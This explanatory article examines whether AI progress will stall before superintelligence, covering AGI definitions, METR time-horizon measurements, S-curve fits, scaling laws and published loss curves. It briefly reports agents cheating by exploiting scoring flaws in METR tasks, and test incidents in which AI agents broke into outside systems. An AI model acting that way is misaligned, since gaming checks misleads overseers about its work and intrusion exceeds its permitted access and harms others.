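# Whether AI progress will stall before superintelligence, and the risks of AI that falls short of it

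## What would it mean for AI to stall before superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms people and large human organisations at almost all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but AI systems are improving, and some researchers expect it within a few years. Others expect a stall first, meaning a period of years in which the most capable AI systems improve little or not at all. A stall would leave the world with weaker AI, which is any AI short of superintelligence. Weaker AI already writes software, proves theorems and talks to hundreds of millions of people every week, so it matters both how likely a stall is and how much harm AI could do if one came.

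### Human level and beyond

Human-level AI, which many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly every cognitive task about as well as a skilled person. It falls somewhere between today's systems and superintelligence. Definitions vary, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several that forecasters and companies use. One is based on whether AI can do most economically valuable work at human level or above, and another is based on how it scores on tests that psychologists developed for people.

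*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long paper mostly from Google DeepMind, defines human-level AI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. It measures superintelligence against tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence reliably outperforms them on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper fixes the technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would make "better than humans" a moving target. Without that limit, the experts could even build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem for them.

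The gap between those two definitions is huge and has no natural dividing line. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, roughly an average of performance over every task a computer could pose. A system that matched experts at every task but never beat them would sit partway along it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an alternative by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which divides generality into five levels. Level four covers most kinds of human cognitive work, and level five covers all of it.

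Real systems are also jagged, very good at some hard tasks and poor at others that look easier. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57% of the way to human level, up from 27% for the older GPT-4, but its scores varied widely between abilities. Those scores are now out of date, but if abilities stay this uneven, an AI that reaches human level on its weakest skills will be far past it on its strongest. "Human level" also has no fixed reference point, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools. A claim that AI will stop at human level therefore has to specify which tasks and which people it refers to. Even then, a million copies of a human-level system working together might count as superintelligence.

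### How developers make a model, and how people use it

Improvement comes from several places, and one of them can dry up while the others keep flowing.

Nearly all leading systems are neural networks, large webs of simple calculating units. Developers set the strengths of the connections between units through training rather than by hand. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that link a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. These formulas have held up well over a limited range, but they forecast prediction error rather than practical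 abilities such as running a business.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to how well it did. People judge the results of some tasks. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, which makes huge numbers of attempts practical. According to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after pretraining have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more.

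Extra computing also helps when people use the model. The computing used at this stage is called inference compute, and many models use it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. An agent is a model with added software that lets it plan, use tools such as a web browser, and work through many steps without a person directing each one.

Bengio and colleagues report that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute. Someone who tracked only model size could therefore see a slowdown that users of the finished product would not notice.

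### Four things people call a stall

People who say AI is about to "hit a wall" may mean that it will reach a permanent ceiling, a level it can never pass. Genewein and colleagues think a ceiling at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems, because people can copy software exactly, speed it up and pool what the copies learn, which they can't do with brains. They accept that physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligent system, but those limits could be very far above human intelligence.

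A plateau lasting years is a stall in the strict sense. Progress stops when a method no longer yields improvements or an input runs out, and it resumes when someone finds a replacement. While it is happening, a plateau looks the same as a permanent ceiling, which is one reason to distrust confident announcements of either.

A slowdown should not be called a stall, though it often is. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, helps show the difference. Suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, AI advances one step a year. If it grows tenfold every two years, each step takes two years, and AI reaches the same level of ability later. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can yet tell whether exponential growth in effective compute produces steady gains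 in ability, exponential gains or something in between.

Last, people could choose to halt progress while the technology still had room to improve, though the halt would last only as long as the agreement behind it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to coordinate a slowdown, which Kahn (2026) covered in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

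Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, plateau, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

### One record, three verdicts

The choice of measure can decide whether a stall seems to have happened. Here is an invented example.

Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each model has four times the time horizon of the one before. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Suppose also that a model with time horizon H completes a task of length L with probability H / (H + L), which is one half when the two are equal. The company tests each model on a benchmark, a standard set of problems, made up entirely of 15-minute tasks. It also offers each model to a firm that needs eight-hour jobs done and will pay only for a model that succeeds at least nine times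 in ten.

| Year | Time horizon | Benchmark score | Success at eight-hour jobs | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 50% | 3% | none |
| 2 | 1 hour | 80% | 11% | none |
| 3 | 4 hours | 94% | 33% | none |
| 4 | 16 hours | 98% | 67% | none |
| 5 | 64 hours | 99.6% | 89% | none |
| 6 | 256 hours | 99.9% | 97% | full |

Task length grows exponentially throughout. The benchmark gains 30 points, then 14, then about 4. By year 4, AI progress appears to have stalled, but only because the test has almost no questions left that the model gets wrong. The firm sees no effect for five years, then the full effect at once.

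The opposite error is also possible. Suppose no better model appears after year 6. The time horizon stops growing immediately, but economic value might rise for another decade as other firms find uses for the existing model. A booming AI industry is therefore weak evidence that AI is still improving.

Genewein and colleagues favour "benchmark stitching", which combines many tests into one scale so that harder tests can still measure progress once AI systems reach the maximum score on easier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, works this way. Stitching helps with the second column of results but not with the last.

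### What people expect

Some people expect AI progress to continue or accelerate. Their simplest argument is that current trends will hold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. The more dramatic argument is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up research further. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195*, an instalment of his AI newsletter, that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, though he added that they might not. However, Genewein and colleagues allow that the present approach may reach its limits by the end of the decade.

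*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is a "normal" technology in the way electricity is, transformative but slow to spread. It will spread slowly, they argue, because companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to change. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* expects slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and rejects the common reading of their view as a prediction that AI will stall. Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of superintelligence, which they call incoherent or impossible depending on the definition, but their main argument does not depend on AI reaching a limit.

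In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the latest statement of this position, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) again expect capabilities to improve quickly. They also describe a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. This is a big exception because the first camp expects such a break.

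Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the current approach to AI is a dead end. He grants that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but he does not think they lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He left Meta to build "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves.

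LeCun supports this with a calculation reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text. At three bytes each, that makes 60 to 90 terabytes, close to all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly two megabytes a second, for a total of 115 terabytes. Since a small child has seen as much raw data as the largest models get from text, LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI.

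The sum is right, but it proves less than it seems to because it counts bytes, and most of what the eye sends is nearly identical to what it sent a moment earlier. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still grow up with human-level intelligence. Developers also train models on images and audio, so few of today's leading systems learn from text alone. LeCun's critics can also point to a series of mathematical results, including an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. These results weaken his argument less than they might seem to, because he concedes that AI can handle symbols, as mathematics requires.

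If LeCun is right, current AI methods will plateau and a different method will go further. He co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which argues that the field should aim for superhuman skill at learning new tasks.

### Why the answer matters

A government that expects superintelligence within a few years has reason to put the danger of losing control of it above almost everything else, and to consider drastic restrictions on who may build or release powerful models. LeCun sees no such danger. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems came from badly designed test environments and were entirely preventable. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would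 make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology, whose likely harms, such as inequality, resemble those of earlier technologies.

Some dangers call for preparation whichever of these forecasts is right. Slow adoption may protect jobs for a while, but Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out that it does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. Kapoor and Narayanan would spread defences across society, while others would rely on keeping dangerous models away from people who would misuse them.

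Existing AI abilities would still become more widely available if the most capable systems stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient algorithms make the computing for a fixed piece of AI work at least four times cheaper each year. If costs kept falling fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

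## Is AI progress slowing down now?

AI was still improving quickly in late 2026, at least on the time horizon, the measure people cite most often in this debate. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The measure covers a narrow kind of work, though, and in records from inside AI companies, agents handle much shorter tasks than METR's results suggest.

### How METR measures a time horizon

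METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as fast as they can. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. According to METR's page of methods and results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

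To get one number out of all this, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, or h divided by 4^(1/β). METR's August 2025 time horizons for GPT-5, as tdo (2025) posted them in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would have a 90% chance of success on tasks that take a person about nine minutes.

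A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each project, so someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

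### From two hours to a working week

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of tasks and raised the estimate for GPT-5 to 3 hours 34 minutes. It put Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, with an estimate of about 12 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

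In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

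A rough check supports the new figure. Going from 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours takes just over four doublings, and the two results came 15 months apart, so each doubling took 3.6 months on average. The exact match is partly luck, because starting from METR's revised estimate for GPT-5 gives 4.3 months, but both figures are much shorter than seven months.

The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days that METR's January tasks gave for the period since 2024, but another change of tasks could easily account for this apparent slowdown. The January change of tasks moved the figure for that period from 109 days to 89.

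The individual estimates are very uncertain. METR first put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A METR (2026) note on the method's limits says its author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Long tasks are the main problem. The January set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the human times for the rest. Most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

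METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A large systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that makes every task look twice as long shifts the horizons of old and new models alike, so it has little effect on the doubling time. One possible bias remains untested. If METR happened to time more skilled people on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too.

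The same proportional increase in task length can also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about two minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes tasks get steadily harder. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, and the leading models had reached an hour by early 2025, so some of the growth in between required little improvement in ability. Growth since then has been at least as fast, even though it has been in the range where longer tasks are steadily harder.

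A criticism that is harder to answer is that AI companies train their models on the same sort of work that METR tests. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, and that most of them were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning engineering, which developers deliberately practise. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. More tasks reduce that problem, but the chart may still reflect progress on whatever the companies are working on hardest.

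METR's November tasks included some that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the test designs from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models' designs a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

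### The S-curve that should have flattened

An S-curve looks like exponential growth at first, but growth slows after a turning point and the curve levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fitted this shape at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025. Its turning point was 6 June 2025, which would mean the fastest growth was already over.

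Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they warn that the two are not directly comparable. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so the same percentage error counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon in minutes, so errors on the early models, whose horizons are very short, barely count, and the last few models largely determine the curve's shape.

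The fit also implies a ceiling. An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at its turning point. In mid-2025 the leading models had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the curve should level off at around three to four hours, about a tenth of a working week. The estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above that when the paper appeared, though its confidence interval was wide enough to leave room for doubt. Opus 4.6 left much less doubt, since the lower end of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours.

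Ge and colleagues' second model treats ability as the product of two S-curves. One represents the base model and reached its turning point in November 2024. The other represents reasoning, which developers had recently begun to train with reinforcement learning, and reaches its turning point on 6 June 2026. This model has held up better than the first because its second turning point is so recent. But an S-curve can at most double after its turning point, and at METR's reported pace, horizons would have nearly tripled between June and late November. Half a year is a short test, but so far the second model does not fit well either.

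METR had explained on its methods page that it doesn't fit S-curves because, with data from only the left-hand side of the curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues would partly agree, since they say that continued exponential growth is plausible and that their aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

Their explanation of why growth has looked exponential is still useful. They prove that if several technologies multiply one another's effects, and each follows an S-curve, the total can keep climbing steeply as long as a new technology takes off before the last one flattens. Growth stops after the final turning point. A smooth line on METR's chart may therefore depend on a continuing supply of new ideas, and the line can't be used to predict when they will run out.

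### Shorter tasks inside the companies

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them in October without help, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a human to step in.

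The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) took the November figures as a sign that AI development could speed up. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the author and investor Ramez Naam, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Naam converted each model's benchmark score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR-style time horizon, then compared it with the horizon in the company's own data on its agents at work. At an 80% success rate, the real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, were more than 100 times as long. Naam found that the gap had widened since June.

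He reports three objections from critics but keeps his conclusion. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for the comparison. This objection is weak for the matched OpenAI model, because the conversion roughly agrees with METR's own results. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, and a model with a 50% horizon of one working week would have an 80% horizon of roughly seven to ten hours. The objection is stronger against the essay's largest ratios, 133 and 177, which depend on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That figure looks too high compared with METR's November results.

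Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research there, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The last objection is that some of the tasks people give agents are impossible, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or the agent lacks access to something it needs. This could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, but the 94% horizon is only a sixteenth of it, so the impossible tasks make the agent's 80% horizon look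 four times shorter than it is. If 20% of tasks were impossible, the measured horizon would be close to zero for any agent.

Impossible tasks distort the results much less at a 50% success rate, but a large gap remains. OpenAI's 46% suggests a 50% horizon of two to four hours, which is about a tenth of a working week or less. Part of the gap may arise because METR measures tasks by the time a newcomer would need, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code. METR also found in earlier work that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program runs automatic checks. So Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as a description of an ordinary day's work.

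OpenAI's figures give Naam less support on the separate question of whether AI is slowing down. If a typical two-to-four-hour task takes three hours, then on METR's curve with β at 1, a rise in success from 23% to 46% means that the 50% horizon grew from about 54 minutes to just over two and a half hours. That is one doubling every four to five months, only a little slower than on METR's chart. The calculation is rough, and the mix of tasks may have changed as researchers learned what agents were good at. Naam found much slower growth in the 80% horizon between June and October, but that comparison covers only four months and uses the success rate most sensitive to impossible tasks. Scores have also climbed steeply on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects.

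### Earlier announcements of a wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, was hitting a wall. OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and the improvement over GPT-3 was so large that people were disappointed when a later release didn't match it.

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better than older models at programming. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done as much as anyone to promote the idea that bigger models would keep getting better, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He may well have been right about pretraining at the time. But OpenAI had already released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering,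 and later progress came from that kind of training. In April 2025, its successor o3 reached a time horizon of about two hours.

GPT-5 again disappointed people in August 2025, because they had been hoping for a leap. One reader of the LessWrong thread thought its 25-minute horizon at an 80% success rate was strong evidence against the accelerating trend in *AI 2027*, and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by the end of the year. The reader was right about that, since Opus 4.5 reached only about twice GPT-5's horizon at a 50% success rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) was also underwhelmed and noted that there had been no very large jump. Yet he calculated that the trend was speeding up, with horizons doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

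There was real evidence of disappointment in 2024 and 2025, but it concerned one method or one product. Still, three false alarms are only weak evidence about whether a fourth would be false. If progress does stop one day, the correct announcement will follow many mistaken ones and will probably sound much like them.

### How the forecasters have done

People who expected steady or rapid progress have also made mistakes, sometimes overestimating progress and sometimes underestimating it. Before GPT-5, Greenblatt found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. That might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but the actual horizon was between two and four hours.

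In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew that forecast because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours with ten months of the year left, and had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Her new guess was more than 100 hours. METR's result for November was about 40 hours, which is well above her first estimate and well below her second, although the two sets of tasks differ. At the current pace, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 100 in about five months, so the progress she first predicted looks somewhat too slow and her revised prediction somewhat too fast.

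*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of the companies' spending on computing. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, but the forecast also covers 2027.

METR's first forecast now looks cautious. In the paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues (2025) predicted that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take a person a month. If the current trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach a month of work in mid-2027, nearly three years before the five years are up.

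### How soon would a stall show up?

METR's estimates of a model's time horizon have usually been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. If the best models stopped improving at 40 hours, the old trend would predict 160 hours after seven months, four times as much, and only then would the gap clearly exceed the measurement error. So a plateau that began in November 2026 might not be obvious on METR's chart until the summer of 2027.

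Even then, METR would need enough tasks of around 160 hours, or a month of work, to see it. Paying several experts for a month each is expensive, so most of the human times would again be estimates. Cotra doubts that such tasks are the right thing to measure. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide between people, but most month-long software projects consist of smaller jobs that a team could share. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by splitting them up, and its time horizon would no longer be a good measure of its capability.

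## Does each step of progress cost more than the last?

If the methods stay the same, each equal improvement in a model's predictions takes several times as much computing as the one before. Reinforcement learning seems to follow a similar rule. This has not slowed AI down so far, because companies have kept multiplying their computing and found methods that need less of it.

### The scaling laws

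A model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is its average error at predicting the tokens in a test text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The error is 0.69 if the probability was 50% and 0.11 if it was 90%.

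In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power law in training compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants that the researchers fitted to the results of many training runs. Weng (2026) points out in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that the law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. The exponent α is only about 0.05, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20).

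Researchers at DeepMind published a more detailed form in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the extra loss from too little data. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. E is the irreducible loss, the error even a perfect predictor would make, because the preceding text doesn't always determine whether the next word is "chocolate" or "cheese".

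Suppose E is 1.5, the other two terms are 0.25 each, and a and b are both 0.3, so the loss is 2.0. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about 100 times the compute and halves each of the two smaller terms, which lowers the loss to 1.75. Another hundredfold increase in compute lowers it to about 1.63, and a third to about 1.56. Each step halves the avoidable part of the loss, but the total falls by less each time and can't go below 1.5, the value of E, with any amount of compute.

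### A poor return

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has written a series of essays on how much compute AI progress takes. He regards a million times the compute for half the loss as a very poor return, and by the standards of most engineering it is. The factor of a million depends on the 2020 formula, which has no irreducible term. With the invented numbers above, halving the total loss is impossible, while halving the avoidable part takes 100 times the compute. In both cases, each further halving requires multiplying the compute again.

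Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would grow a millionfold in six years, and under the 2020 formula the loss would fall by about 11% every year for as long as the growth lasted.

It is also unclear why halving the loss should matter. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a talk by the team that built that model, OpenAI's convention was that each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase in compute. On the 2020 formula, such an increase lowers the loss by about a fifth, which would be the difference between GPT-3, which could write plausible paragraphs, and GPT-4, which could pass professional exams. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* also reports that small falls in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model does.

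This can happen because loss is an average over every token, including the many that are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand determines whether an argument is right, and a new model gives the correct token a 90% probability where the old one gave it 10%. The average loss falls by only 0.002, or about 0.25% at the losses OpenAI has published, but the new model could usually get the argument right where the old one usually got it wrong.

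These points show that the millionfold increase in compute in Ord's example can't be read as the amount needed to make AI twice as capable. They don't show that more compute brings a good return in ability. Estimating that return requires comparing loss with measured ability.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

Companies kept their loss figures secret until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, as part of a proposal for limits on pretraining. Kaplan (2026) replied twelve days later with Anthropic's, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table's numbers come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both sets of data. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so OpenAI's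 losses cannot be compared with Anthropic's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

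o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though the two have almost the same loss. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o. If that is right, the gap comes from what OpenAI added after pretraining, mostly reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. GPT-4.5, a larger pretrained model without that reasoning training, had a 3% lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, still well short of o3. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound.

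OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The view in late 2024 that progress from pretraining was slowing, set out in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, therefore described OpenAI's next year fairly well, but pretraining was not finished. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026.

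By the 2020 formula, going from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take about 30 times the compute if methods stayed the same. The true factor could be quite different, since OpenAI measures loss on its own code and nobody outside the company knows the right exponent for it. At Anthropic, at least, enormous training runs do not explain the improvement. Sam McCandlish, another of its co-founders, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, and often far fewer. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the gain in ability. The scaling laws predict how much compute an improvement takes when methods stay fixed, but Anthropic keeps changing its methods. Finding better ones takes experiments, which use a great deal of compute that the count for a single training run leaves out.

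Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so a real improvement could have looked like no improvement. That might help explain the flat stretch, though not the steep fall in 2026.

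The steep fall in loss also improved ability less than one might expect. Cotra and Denain found no matching acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to 凤凰网. In the table, too, the score rose by about 3.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, but by about 1.9 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, even though Astra also benefited from another year and a half of work on reinforcement learning. A given fall in loss may now improve ability less, or a point at the top of the scale may represent a larger improvement than a point lower down. With so few models, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

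### Reinforcement learning was cheap at first

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord makes a separate argument about the training that produced o1 and o3. He compares two OpenAI charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. One chart varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other varies the compute o1 uses to think before it answers. Using 100 times as much compute for thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

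The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep. Because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, the same improvement requires squaring the factor by which compute grows. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times the compute to achieve what 100 times achieves at the thinking stage. A later chart for o3 roughly confirms this, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% as compute increases ten-thousandfold. Straight lines through the two sets of results give factors of about 4,000 and 7,500 for a rise from 20% to 80%, so 10,000 is a little high, but this hardly affects the conclusion.

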